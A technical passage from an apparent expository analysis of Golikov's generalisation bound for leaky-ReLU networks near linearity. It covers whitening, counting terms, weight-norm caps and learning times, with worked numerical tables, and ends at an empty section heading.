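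The table shows the counting term of g₂ for 60,000 images. The 16-bit values also apply to g₁ at 32 bits, because g₁ has half as many numbers and each takes twice as many bits.

| Image size | d | 16 bits | 32 bits | 32 bits, without whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 49 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 14×14 | 196 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.9 |
| 28×28 | 784 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 7.6 |

At 32 bits the term stays below 1/2 for up to about 676 inputs, or images of 26×26 pixels. For full-size MNIST it exceeds the error of random guessing even before we add the margin risk and the distance. On 7×7 images, about 4,400 training examples bring the term down to 1/2, while the direct count of the 64-unit network requires about 142,000.

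The theorem requires t to be fixed in advance, but choosing the stopping time after training loosens the bound only slightly. A union bound over 1,000 candidate times adds ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to a numerator of about 2,180, so the term remains 0.13.

### What whitening saves and what it costs

Without whitening, the average of (w·xᵢ)² depends on the matrix Ĉ, so the path of the linear network depends on Ĉ as well as on the label correlations. Ĉ is symmetric, so it has d(d+1)/2 independent entries. For 7×7 images, g₂ then depends on 1,323 numbers instead of 98. The count grows as d², so the counting term grows as d instead of √d. Golikov expects a similar theorem to hold for unwhitened data, but its counting term would be useful only for very small images (last column of the table).

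The saving may reduce accuracy. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) studied networks with a fully connected first layer whose initial weights favour no direction. They proved that such a network can use the inputs only through the inner products between examples, and that whitening removes information from these products. If there are no more examples than dimensions and the whitening includes the test inputs, no usable information is left. In their experiments on such data, the networks performed at chance on new images.

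Their theory predicts that whitening has a minimal effect when the number of examples m is much larger than the dimension d. On CIFAR-10, however, networks trained on whitened images were still 20% worse at the largest sample size, with ten examples per dimension. The 7×7 digits have 1,224 examples per dimension, so whitening should do much less harm, but these experiments do not measure it.

Whitening does more harm when training is stopped early. In ordinary linear regression under gradient flow, the weights along a direction with variance λ approach their final values at the rate e^(−λt). Gradient flow therefore fits the directions of large variance first. If these carry the signal and the others mostly noise, stopping early avoids fitting much of the noise. Whitening sets every λ to 1, so the network learns signal and noise at the same speed.

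Saxe and colleagues showed that deep linear networks also learn strong relations between inputs and outputs before weak ones. But a network with one output and whitened inputs has only one such relation, the direction of b, so depth cannot restore the lost order. That order would have helped in partly trained networks, the only ones for which Golikov's bound is non-vacuous.

### Rounding and the correlation matrix

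In the counting argument, b is a list of p-bit numbers, but gradient flow uses real numbers, and a computer rounds intermediate results throughout training instead of rounding b once. Two training sets with the same rounded b can therefore lead to slightly different weights. We can repair this by defining the proxy as the network trained with the rounded b and adding the effect of the rounding to the distance term. Since b has length at most 1, its entries lie between −1 and 1, and 32 bits divide that range into steps of about 5 × 10^(−10), an error that is harmless unless training magnifies it enormously.

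On this view, p is more a choice made in the proof than a property of the computer. With 16 bits, the steps are about 3 × 10^(−5) and the counting term for 7×7 images falls from 0.13 to 0.10. With 8 bits it would fall to 0.07, but steps of 0.008 could noticeably change the scores. Part of the 0.13 therefore comes from the storage format and has little to do with how the network learns. Golikov also tried a bound based on the VC dimension, but it was numerically larger. The paper calls the counting bound very naive and the main obstacle to a smaller total when ε is small.

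The assumption that C is known has larger consequences. Gradient flow trains on inputs whitened with Ĉ, which is computed from the sample, while the theorem evaluates the network on inputs transformed with C. A transformation fixed in advance adds no parameters to the proxy, but if the finished classifier used Ĉ, the transformation would depend on the sample and count as part of the proxy. Its d(d+1)/2 parameters would then return us to the last column of the table.

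In practice one would substitute Ĉ for C, as Golikov suggests, but strictly speaking the theorem does not cover the resulting classifier. For Gaussian inputs with m = 60,000, the two matrices would differ by at most about 6% in any direction when d = 49, and by at most about 24% when d = 784. A cleaner solution is to estimate C from a separate set of unlabelled images. The count would then remain valid because the estimate would not depend on the training sample.

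The proof bounds the distance between f and g on training inputs whitened with Ĉ, but the training risk in the theorem uses inputs transformed with C. The bound on the distance at every input can close this gap, though it makes the constants somewhat larger.

### Linear in the input or linear in the weights

Much of the theory of wide networks relies on a different kind of linearity. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that a kernel governs the training of a network and stays constant when the width is infinite. Like the matrix H of Arora and colleagues, this kernel is built from the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) reported in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that an infinitely wide network trains like its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights, and that networks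 of practical size nearly do so.

The expansion is linear in the weights but generally not in the input x. Training it with the squared error is a convex problem, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) uses this to study the test error of wide networks through that of the kernel method. A linear network's score is linear in x, but training the network is not a convex problem once it has a hidden layer. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) points out that depth changes how a linear network learns even though it adds no new functions.

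The smallest example is the score v·w·x with both weights starting at 0.1. The slope reaches 1 if both weights grow to 1. At those weights, the first-order Taylor expansion around the starting point gives a slope of only 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.19, because it omits the product of the two changes. As v grows, the same change in w has a larger effect on the score, so the derivatives that define the kernel change during training.

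How much a linear network's features change during training depends on the initialisation and the width. *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks* (Tu, Aranguri and Jacot, 2024) gives a formula that covers a lazy regime, an active regime and mixtures of the two. In a mixture, the network is lazy along the singular values of the learned matrix that lie below a threshold and active along those above it. Linearity in the input therefore does not determine whether a network's features stay fixed.

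Golikov's proxies are not linear in either sense. They contain the leaky ReLU, so they are not linear in x, and their weights come from a linear network whose features may change. Arora and colleagues also bound a trained network by comparing it with a simpler one, but their comparison becomes accurate as the width grows, whereas Golikov's does so as ε shrinks.

### Uniform convergence with more examples than dimensions

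The counting term is a uniform bound, and Nagarajan and Kolter showed that such bounds can fail even for linear classifiers. Their theorem requires at least order m·ln m noise coordinates. Golikov's setting excludes this case because it requires m to be at least d. The counting term would also be large enough in that case to reveal the problem, since it is already 3.3 at d = m for g₁ with 32-bit numbers.

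But having more examples than dimensions does not rule out a failure. In their ReLU experiment with two spheres, the training points outnumber the 1,000 input dimensions at every sample size. The networks in Golikov's theorem could not learn this task at any ε, because without biases, moving a point from the inner sphere to the outer one multiplies its score by 1.1 and leaves its sign unchanged. Adding a constant input coordinate would remove that obstacle, so we need a more general reason.

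The distance between the trained network and its proxy is small relative to the length of the input, at every input and for every training set that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. With high probability, the risk on the sample is close to the risk on the distribution for all possible proxies at once, and the same then holds for every network that stays close to its proxy. An accurate network that misclassifies a whole sample with the same distribution as its training set, as in the counterexamples, can therefore occur only on an excluded set of samples of small probability. For an ordinary ReLU network, the distance is too large for this argument, so the theorem does not rule out such failures.

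Nagarajan and Kolter also considered a proxy in their linear example. Deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with few parameters and a small bound, but no two-sided uniform bound can transfer this guarantee to the original classifier. Negrea and colleagues replied that uniform convergence only has to cover the proxy, while other arguments can handle the difference between the proxy and the original. They demonstrated this for linear regression with more features than examples, where the trained predictor fits the noisy labels exactly. Their proxy is the predictor that would result from noise-free labels. The difference between the two predictors is small only on average over the random noise, so they need a separate probabilistic argument to bound it. Golikov can bound the corresponding difference directly from the equations of gradient flow.

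## How nonlinearity and growing weights enter the bound

The counting term covers the proxy's own generalisation gap. The remaining term in Golikov's bound covers the distance between the proxy and the trained network. It has the form

Φ · v(t) · u(t)^(L−1) · ε^κ / γ,

where u limits the norm of every layer after training for a time t, v limits how strongly the trained weights depend on the nonlinearity, and Φ collects constants. The order κ is 1 for the proxy g₁ and 2 for g₂.

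### From weights to scores

Let W₁(τ) and W₂(τ) be the layers of a two-layer network trained for time t with nonlinearity τ, on fixed data and from fixed initial weights. The trained network f uses the weights at τ = ε, and the proxy g₁ uses those at τ = 0. Both use the activation φ with nonlinearity ε. We can therefore turn g₁ into f by moving τ from 0 to ε in the weights alone, and adding up the resulting changes in the score W₂φ(W₁x) gives the difference between their scores.

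Write W₁′ and W₂′ for the derivatives of the layers with respect to τ. The score changes at a rate with two parts, one for each layer. Since φ never lengthens a vector and its slope is at most 1, the rate is at most

( ‖W₂′‖·‖W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖·‖W₁′‖ ) · ‖x‖.

With two layers, if all the norms are at most u and all the derivatives at most v, the scores of f and g₁ differ by at most 2uv‖x‖ε. With L layers, the bound has L terms, each with one derivative and L − 1 norms, so the scores differ by at most L·v·u^(L−1)·‖x‖·ε.

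This step can be quite accurate. In the earlier example with one hidden unit, suppose the two weights start equal. After training they are close to 1, and each grows by about 0.25 per unit of τ. With these true values in place of u and v, the formula gives 2 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05 for ε = 0.1, compared with an actual difference of 0.0497.

The bound needs the average distance on new data and on the training set. A whitened input has an average squared length of d, so its average length is at most √d, and new data contribute L√d. On the training set a sharper estimate is available, because the average squared length of W₁x̃ᵢ over whitened inputs is exactly ‖W₁‖_F². This Frobenius norm is at most ρβ before training, and the proof shows that it stays below ρu. The part with W₁′ then contributes 1 and each of the other L − 1 parts contributes ρ. The total is

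Φ₁ = L√d + 1 + (L−1)ρ.

### Why the linear correction turns ε into ε²

The correction in g₂ works because f − g₁ is nearly linear in x. Nonlinearity enters through both the activation and the trained weights, so to bound the remainder, we give the activation nonlinearity η and use weights trained with nonlinearity τ. We then differentiate the score with respect to τ.

At η = 0 this derivative is linear in x, so a least-squares fit on inputs that span all d directions removes it completely. The remainder at η = ε builds up as η goes from 0 to ε, so it is proportional to ε. Integrating this remainder over τ from 0 to ε gives a second factor of ε.

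The price is a larger constant. Changing η alters the output of each hidden unit by at most the size of its input, and this can happen in any of the L − 1 hidden layers. The fit also contributes an error of its own, because it responds to the nonlinear remainder on the training set. On new data the function contributes L and the fit 1 + (L−1)ρ, both multiplied by √d. On the training set each contributes 1 + (L−1)ρ. Together,

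Φ₂ = (L−1) · [ (L + 1 + (L−1)ρ)·√d + 2(1 + (L−1)ρ) ].

The table gives both constants for 7×7 images. A first layer of rank one has ρ = 1, and a random 64×49 matrix has ρ of about 3.7.

| Depth L | Φ₁ at ρ = 1 | Φ₂ at ρ = 1 | Φ₁ at ρ = 3.7 | Φ₂ at ρ = 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 19 | 56 |
| 3 | 24 | 96 | 29 | 193 |
| 5 | 40 | 320 | 51 | 709 |

For two layers and ε = 0.01, the correction reduces the distance term by a factor of 50 at ρ = 1 and about 33 at ρ = 3.7. At depth 5, these factors fall to about 12 and 7, respectively.

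### The cap on the layer norms

The remaining step is to find u and v without training the network. Gradient flow changes each layer in proportion to the residuals rᵢ = yᵢ − f(x̃ᵢ), whose size we measure in two ways. The total error T is the root mean square of the residuals. The projected error P is the length of the vector (1/m) Σᵢ rᵢx̃ᵢ, which measures the part of the residuals that a linear function of the input could still fit. P is never larger than T.

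The leaky ReLU with nonlinearity τ is a mixture of the identity and the ReLU:

φ(z) = (1 − τ)·z + τ·max(0, z).

Through the identity part, the residuals act on the weights only by way of the vector whose length is P. Through the ReLU part, a unit receives a signal only from the examples on which it is active. These may leave out exactly the examples whose contributions would have cancelled the others, so only T limits this part. For two layers,

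d‖W₁‖/dt ≤ ( (1−τ)P + τT ) · ‖W₂‖,

d‖W₂‖/dt ≤ (1−τ)P · ‖W₁‖ + τT · ‖W₁‖_F.

The ReLU could have made the bound depend on width again, because setting some entries of a matrix to zero can increase its spectral norm, although it never increases the Frobenius norm. The proof therefore has to use Frobenius norms wherever the ReLU part acts, and for an n×n hidden layer these can be √n times as large as the spectral norm. Golikov avoids this factor by taking Frobenius norms only of rank-one matrices, for which the two norms are equal, and of the first layer applied to the training inputs, for which their ratio is ρ. Later layers enter only through their spectral norms. Since ρ can't exceed √d, which is 7 for these images, Φ stays bounded at any width, although with a random first layer ρ gets closer to √d as the width grows.

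The next step replaces both errors, T and P, with upper bounds on their values before training. Let s be the length of the vector b of label correlations. Since the labels are ±1, s² is the share of their mean square that the best linear predictor explains on the training set, so s is at most 1. The initial scores have a root mean square of at most ρβ^L, so T starts at no more than 1 + ρβ^L and P at no more than s + ρβ^L. Gradient flow never increases T, but the proof has to assume that P doesn't rise above its starting value.

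With these constants in place of the errors, one equation covers all layers:

du/dt = s̄ · u^(L−1), where s̄ = (1−ε)(s + ρβ^L) + ε(L−1)(1 + ρβ^L).

The factor u^(L−1) appears because a layer's gradient contains the norms of the other L − 1 layers. The rate s̄ is close to s when ε and β are small. At depth 2, the difference s̄ − s approaches ε(1 − s) as β goes to 0.

The starting value u(0) is slightly above β, because the first layer's Frobenius norm contributes to the growth of the later layers. It equals β·s̄_ρ/s̄, where s̄_ρ is s̄ with its second term multiplied by ρ. The printed theorem uses √ρ instead, but the derivation gives ρ. With s = 0.6, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 3.7, the two values of u differ by about 3%.

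The equation has the solutions

u(t) = u(0)·e^(s̄t) for L = 2,

u(t) = ( u(0)^(2−L) − (L−2)·s̄·t )^(−1/(L−2)) for L ≥ 3.

### The cap on the sensitivity to nonlinearity

The derivatives W₁′ and W₂′ start at zero, because the initial weights do not depend on the activation. For two layers, Golikov bounds both by the solution of

dv/dt = s̄·v + (1+ρ)u²·v + (1 + ρβ²)·u + ρu³, with v(0) = 0.

The last two terms create a difference between networks with slightly different activations. Making the activation more nonlinear weakens the signal that passes through negative units, which changes the gradients even if the residuals stay the same. This effect gives the term (1 + ρβ²)u. The new activation also changes the scores by up to ρu², which changes the residuals. The residuals act on each layer through the other layer's norm, so this second effect gives the term ρu³.

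The first two terms amplify an existing difference. If one layer's weights differ by v, the gradient of the other layer differs by up to s̄v. The scores on the training set also differ by up to (1+ρ)uv, which changes the residuals and, through them, the gradients by up to (1+ρ)u²v.

Since u is known, the equation for v is linear and has an explicit solution:

v(t) = u(t) · e^(h(t)) · ∫₀ᵗ (1 + ρβ² + ρu²) · e^(−h) dt, where h = (1+ρ)u²/(2s̄).

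Golikov writes the integral in terms of incomplete gamma functions. While the weights are small, h is close to zero and v is roughly u·t, so the distance term is about Φ·u²·t·ε^κ/γ.

For L layers the equation becomes

dv/dt = [ (L−1)·s̄·u^(L−2) + (1 + (L−1)ρ)·u^(2L−2) ]·v + (L−1)·u^(L−1)·( 1 + ρβ^L + ρu^L ),

and the exponent h becomes (1 + (L−1)ρ)·u^L/(L·s̄).

The derivation seems to drop a factor of ρ. The inequality for the later layers contains the Frobenius norm of W₁, which can be as large as ρu, but the equation for v uses only u in its place. The equation is therefore correct for ρ = 1, where the bound is strongest. For larger ρ, multiplying every term except the one with s̄ by ρ corrects it. While the weights are small, this raises v by at most a factor of ρ, and the width still does not appear.

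When differentiating, the proof also treats the set of negative units on each training example as fixed. But changing τ can change when a unit switches sign on an example, and the unit's slope on that example jumps by τ at the switch. One jump changes the gradient by order τ/m, which is tiny for m = 60,000 examples, but the proof doesn't bound the combined effect of many jumps.

### How the factors combine

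Suppose a two-layer network on 7×7 images has ε = 0.01, β = 0.1, ρ = 1 and s = 0.6. The table lists the resulting caps and second-order distance term before division by γ. The second column gives each layer's norm in a linear network with the same β and s, from the exact solution for suitably aligned initial weights.

| Time t | Norm in the linear network | Cap u | Cap v | Φ₂·u·v·ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
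| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 3.4 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.2 | 36 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 2.2 | 14,000 | 97 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 4.0 | 2 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^10 |

With a margin of γ = 0.05, the distance term is about 0.02 at t = 2, about 0.14 at t = 3, and more than 2 at t = 4. The first-order proxy would already be 0.88 at t = 2.

The nonlinearity affects the bound almost entirely through ε^κ. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 divides the second-order term by about 100 and hardly changes u and v. The initial scale β affects the bound through u. At a fixed time, halving β in a two-layer network roughly divides the early distance by four, but a network with smaller initial weights takes longer to learn.

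The ratio ρ appears both in Φ and in the exponent h, so its effect grows with time. For the same u, the exponent is more than twice as large at ρ = 3.7 as at ρ = 1. The input dimension d has a milder effect because it enters only through Φ, as √d. At ρ = 1, going from 7×7 to 28×28 images raises Φ₂ for two layers from 32 to 116.

Depth affects the bound in several ways. Φ₂ grows roughly as L², the nonlinear part of s̄ includes every hidden layer, and the product v·u^(L−1) contains the layer norms to the power 2L − 2 even without the exponential. Large norms therefore increase the bound more in a deep network, while norms well below 1 make the product smaller.

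### Why the caps blow up

For two layers, u grows exponentially in time and v contains the exponential of u². The distance term therefore grows as an exponential of an exponential, as the last rows of the table illustrate. For three or more layers, u reaches infinity at the finite time

t = u(0)^(2−L) / ((L−2)·s̄).

With L = 3, u(0) = 0.1 and s̄ = 0.6, this happens at t ≈ 16.7. The bound gives no information about the network from then on.

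This kind of growth does occur early in training. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies ReLU networks whose weights start close to zero. The scores are then also close to zero, so the paper approximates the loss by a linear function of the scores. For the squared error, this amounts to holding the residuals fixed. Under this approximation, if the weights start along certain directions, their norm grows exponentially in networks with two layers and diverges in finite time in networks with more than two. But the paper uses the approximation only while the scores are small. Afterwards, the true gradient flow typically slows down as it approaches a minimum or another point where the gradient vanishes.

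Golikov's cap u is computed with the errors fixed at their initial values throughout training, so it keeps growing at the initial rate. In a linear network with aligned weights, however, the projected error falls from about s to zero as the network learns, and each norm levels off at s^(1/L), or 0.77 in the example.

For linear networks, the levelling-off does not depend on alignment. Let N be the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of all layers and w their product. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, give an equation that, for one output and whitened data, reads

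dN/dt = 2L · ( w·b − ‖w‖² ).

The right-hand side is negative whenever w is longer than s, so the total norm then shrinks. The layers cannot become arbitrarily large while their product stays small, because gradient flow keeps certain differences between adjacent layers constant. Wendin and Altafini use this to prove that the weights stay bounded for all time and converge from any initial values.

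A similar calculation rules out a blow-up in the leaky-ReLU network itself. Multiplying one layer by a positive constant multiplies the score by the same constant. Under gradient flow, the squared Frobenius norm of each layer therefore grows at twice the average of rᵢ·f(x̃ᵢ). If q is the root mean square of the scores, this rate is at most 2(q − q²), which never exceeds 1/2, so each layer's squared Frobenius norm grows by at most t/2 by time t. In the example, this limits the norms to about 1.7 at t = 6, where u is 4.0, and to about 7 at t = 100, where u is of order 10^25.

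For a two-layer network, one could avoid the double exponential by using the smaller of the two limits. One would still need the early, exponential cap, because it shrinks with β. For deeper networks, the alternative limit has the drawback that the initial Frobenius norms of the n×n layers grow with the width.

Even with u held constant, v would grow exponentially, so better control of u would not be enough to make v level off. The true sensitivity can settle at a constant, as in the example with one hidden unit, where it is 0.25 per layer. In that example, a change in the weights alters the scores, and gradient flow then counteracts that change. The proof takes the norm of every term, which discards the signs, so the equation for v counts this feedback, (1+ρ)u²v, as growth.

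Golikov notes that the caps on the weights are probably loose and expects that accounting for the falling loss would make u grow more slowly or stay bounded. The distance term would then diverge much more slowly, but Golikov leaves this improvement to future work.

### The assumption on the projected error

The constant s̄ relies on P never exceeding its initial value. Under gradient flow, the total error T falls, but T² is the sum of P² and the squared error that remains after the best linear fit to the residuals. A nonlinear network could in principle reduce the second term while P rises.

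This cannot happen in a linear network, because training changes only the linear part of the residuals. T² therefore equals P² plus the constant 1 − s², so P falls whenever T does. The assumption also holds when m = d, because a linear function can then fit any residuals exactly and P equals T. Neither case covers a leaky-ReLU network trained on 60,000 images with 49 pixels each.

The evidence for that case is experimental. Golikov tracked the projected error of two-layer networks on MNIST, with large and small initial weights and with ε up to 1, and the assumption held in every run. The paper conjectures a stronger property that would imply the assumption, namely that the gradients of the total and the projected loss never point in opposing directions overall. It proves this for ε = 0. The property should extend to sufficiently small ε, but the proof technique can guarantee it only over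 a range of ε that shrinks towards zero as training continues, again because the caps on the weights are too loose.

We can drop the assumption by using P ≤ T, which replaces s by 1 in s̄, but growth is then faster. In the example, s̄ rises from 0.61 to 1.01, and the distance term at t = 3, before division by γ, rises from 0.007 to 2.4. The cap u reaches its former value of 0.63 at t ≈ 1.8 instead of t = 3, so we would have to stop training much earlier.

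One can check the assumption by monitoring P during training, but a guarantee that depends on this check is not a priori. Before training, one must either accept the assumption based on the experiments or use the larger s̄.

### Other data, training methods and architectures

Whitening simplifies the distance term as well as the count of the proxies. The proof uses the spectral norms of the matrix of training inputs and of its pseudo-inverse, which computes the least-squares fit. For whitened data these norms are exactly √m and 1/√m. For raw data they would depend on the sample, and the second would be large if the inputs hardly varied in some direction.

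Golikov expects the argument to carry over to gradient descent with finite step sizes, and probably to momentum, which combines each step with earlier ones. Methods such as Adam are harder to handle because they divide one matrix by another entry by entry, and there is no obvious way to bound the norm of the result.

The reasoning behind ε² applies to convolutional networks with leaky ReLUs but not to transformers, because attention layers are nonlinear even at ε = 0. Max-pooling is also nonlinear at any ε, so Golikov suggests replacing it with a mixture that equals average-pooling, which is linear, at ε = 0 and max-pooling at ε = 1.

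Even for convolutional networks, the general argument shows only that the distance shrinks as ε². The formulas for u, v and Φ come from the equations of a fully connected network, so a numerical bound for another architecture would require deriving all three again.

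## How long the network may be trained before the bound fails

The distance term in Golikov's bound grows with the training time t, so the bound is useful only if the network learns something before the term becomes too large. No formula gives the time a leaky-ReLU network needs to learn. Golikov therefore calculates the learning time of the linear network and assumes that the nearly linear one takes no longer.

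### The learning curve of a linear network

Consider a two-layer linear network with one output and whitened inputs. The data enter its training only through b, the vector of label correlations, which has length s. Suppose the initial weights are aligned with the data: the first layer has rank one and responds only to the direction of b, the output row picks up exactly that response, and both layers have norm β. Saxe and colleagues showed that gradient flow preserves this arrangement. Training then changes only the norm a that the two layers share, and the score of an input is a² times its coordinate along b. The norm grows at the rate

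da/dt = a(s − a²).

Here s − a² is the part of the correlation that the network has yet to learn, and the factor a is the norm of the other layer. It follows that a² grows at the rate 2a²(s − a²), which gives

a(t)² = s·e^(2st) / ( e^(2st) − 1 + s/β² ).

This curve is S-shaped. It starts with a long plateau near zero, then rises steeply and levels off at s. Golikov's paper prints the right-hand side as the norm itself, but at t = 0 it equals β², so it must be the squared norm. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, give it in the correct form. The slip does no damage, because Golikov's later steps use the learning time, which comes from an earlier and correct equation. The network has learned a fraction α of the correlation when a² = αs, which happens at

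t = (1/2s) · ln( α(s − β²) / ((1 − α)β²) ).

For s = 0.5, the network reaches the halfway point at t ≈ 3.9 when β = 0.1 and at t ≈ 13.1 when β = 0.001. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 units of time in both cases, so smaller initial weights lengthen only the plateau before it.

### Stronger directions first

If a network has several outputs, the correlations between inputs and labels form a matrix. Its singular value decomposition splits it into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength s. If the weights start aligned with these directions, each pair follows its own S-shaped curve, independently of the others. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) worked out the timing for a closely related problem in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. For very small β, a direction of strength s rises abruptly after a time of about ln(1/β²)/(2s),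 so a direction twice as strong takes half as long.

For two directions with strengths 0.8 and 0.4, a network with β = 0.001 is halfway through learning the first at t ≈ 8.5 and the second at t ≈ 16.1. It has nearly finished the first before it begins the second. At β = 0.1 the two times are 2.7 and 4.6, and the learning periods overlap. Wendin and Altafini observed the same difference in a five-layer linear network, which learned its singular values one by one from small initial weights but in no visible order from large ones.

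Random initial weights are not aligned with the data, so the formula only approximates training that starts from them. Saxe and colleagues found that it agreed reasonably well with simulations that started from small random weights. For the first stage of training, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* that a linear network with vanishing initial weights leaves the origin along a path on which every layer has rank one. They conjectured that it then adds one rank at a time. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that learning is stepwise over a whole training run is an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

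The order in which a network learns directions also depends on the training method. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), an idealised version of the optimiser Muon learns all directions at the same speed, so the weaker ones finish first. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, found that noise from small batches restores the one-at-a-time order.

Golikov's setting has only the single direction b, so the order is irrelevant there and only the length of the plateau matters.

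### The direction settles before the scores grow

During the plateau, the loss hardly changes, but the network can already learn to classify. While the scores are tiny, the residuals are almost equal to the labels, and the equations of gradient flow become

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀbᵀ and dW₂/dt = (W₁b)ᵀ.

Training changes only the part of the first layer that responds to b. This part and the output row reinforce each other, and both grow as e^(st). The product w = W₂W₁, which determines the scores, therefore has a component along b that grows as e^(2st) and a component perpendicular to b that grows only as e^(st). The ratio of the first component to the second grows as e^(st), however small β is.

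For a random 64×49 first layer and an output row of the same spectral norm, w starts almost at right angles to b, and the network classifies inputs about as accurately as chance. With s = 0.5, the angle shrinks to about 15° by t = 2.3. The sign of the score depends only on the direction of w, so the network then classifies most inputs as the best linear fit would, although its scores are still of order β².

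Atanasov and colleagues call this effect silent alignment. In their analysis of the two-layer linear network, the directions settle within a time of order 1/s, but the loss begins to fall only after a time of order ln(s/β²)/s. They also found the effect in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. They measured how well the network's kernel, the table of similarities built from its gradients, matched the labels. The match settled at around t = 50, and the loss began to fall at around t = 300. Without whitening the effect is weaker, because the first layer initially turns towards a direction distorted by the input correlations and must turn again later.

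Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, extended the analysis to networks that learn very many directions at once. The networks start with the output layer at zero and the first layer randomly oriented. As the initial scale goes to zero, the directions align in a time independent of that scale, while the predictions remain near zero and the loss stays at its initial value. The singular values grow later, largest first, on a timescale proportional to the logarithm of the inverse scale.

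The theory is less complete for ReLU networks. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) points out that earlier analyses of these networks' alignment phase either required the initial weights to vanish or made strict assumptions about the data.

### Taking the initial weights to zero

We can now insert the learning time into the distance term, which is Φ·v·u^(L−1)·ε^κ/γ, where u and v are the caps on the layer norms and on their sensitivity to the nonlinearity. Take L = 2 and ρ = 1. Let r be the factor by which the squared norm has grown in the aligned linear network, so that a² = rβ² and α = rβ²/s. As long as a² is much smaller than s, the training time is

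t ≈ ln r / (2s).

The cap u grows at the rate s̄, which is s + ε(1 − s) for vanishing β and so slightly exceeds the true rate s. At the time just given, u² = β²·r^(s̄/s). The weights are still small, so v ≈ u·t. Finally, write the margin as γ = α/q, where a larger q means a smaller margin. The distance term becomes

Φ·ε^κ · β²·r^(s̄/s) · (ln r / 2s) · (sq / rβ²) = Φ·ε^κ · (q/2) · r^(ε(1−s)/s) · ln r.

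The initial scale β cancels, so for fixed r and q the term tends to a finite value as β goes to 0, while α and γ both shrink in proportion to β².

No other scaling achieves this. To learn a fixed fraction α, the network must grow by the factor r = αs/β², which increases without limit as β shrinks. The excess of s̄ over s then acts for longer and longer. If the margin shrinks faster than α, the factor q diverges instead.

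For practical values of β, the condition is less severe than the limit suggests, because it depends on r only through a logarithm and a small power. The table gives the second-order term for β = 0.001, ε = 0.01, s = 0.5, d = 49 and q = 10, using the full formulas for u and v.

| Fraction learned, α | Growth factor r | Time t | Distance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.04 |
| 0.002 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.12 |
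| 0.02 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 10.9 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 250,000 | 13.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 450,000 | 15.3 | about 80,000 |

The term is still moderate when the network has learned a tenth of the correlation, but it exceeds 1 when the network has learned half. Reducing β to 0.000001 raises the value for α = 0.1 from 0.24 to 0.65.

Golikov proves a finite limit for the regime in the first row. Jacot and colleagues note that at any fixed time the weights tend to zero along with their initial values, and r = 10 corresponds to a fixed time. With β = 0.001, the scores are of order 0.00001, although the labels are ±1, and the training loss has fallen from 0.5 by only about 0.000005. "Partly trained" therefore means that the outputs are still close to zero and the network has learned mainly their signs, which largely agree with those of the best linear classifier.

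### A worked example

With r = q = 10 and s = 0.5, the exponent ε(1 − s)/s equals ε. For 7×7 images, the first-order proxy has Φ = 16 and a distance term of 184·ε·10^ε, while the second-order proxy has Φ = 32 and a distance term of 368·ε²·10^ε.

| Nonlinearity ε | Second-order term | First-order term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 23 |
| 1 (ReLU) | 3,700 | 1,800 |

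At ε = 0.01, the second-order proxy's term would be vacuous without the linear correction. The correction requires a counting term of about 0.13 at 32 bits per number, so the total passes 1/2 at ε ≈ 0.03 even if the margin risk on the training set is zero.

The example is favourable in several ways. The next table changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
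| Worked example | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Random 64×49 first layer, ρ = 3.7 | 0.002 | 0.27 |
| Unaligned start, same margin | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| No assumption on the projected error | 0.004 | 0.37 |
| Three layers | 0.002 | 0.26 |

The value for ρ = 3.7 includes the factor of ρ that appears to be missing from the equation for v. As printed, the theorem gives about 0.07 at ε = 0.01.

The row for the unaligned start concerns the learning time. If the first layer initially maps b to zero, as a random rank-one layer nearly does, the component of w along b is β²(r − 1/r)/4 when an aligned network would have reached rβ². The scores are thus about a quarter as large as the formula predicts. This shortfall remains even as β approaches zero, because the training time stays finite. To reach the same scores, the network must train until r is about 40, at t ≈ 3.7 instead of 2.3.

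Without the assumption that the projected error never rises, the larger s̄ multiplies the term by nearly 10.

For three or more layers, α and γ must shrink as β^L, and the plateau is much longer. With three layers and β = 0.001, growth by a factor of 10 takes about 1,070 units of time. If the growth factor exceeds a certain limit, the cap u becomes infinite before training ends. This limit is about 81 for L = 3, s = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. Golikov finds that the term stays finite for very deep networks only if ε falls in proportion to 1/(L − 1).

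### Choosing the margin

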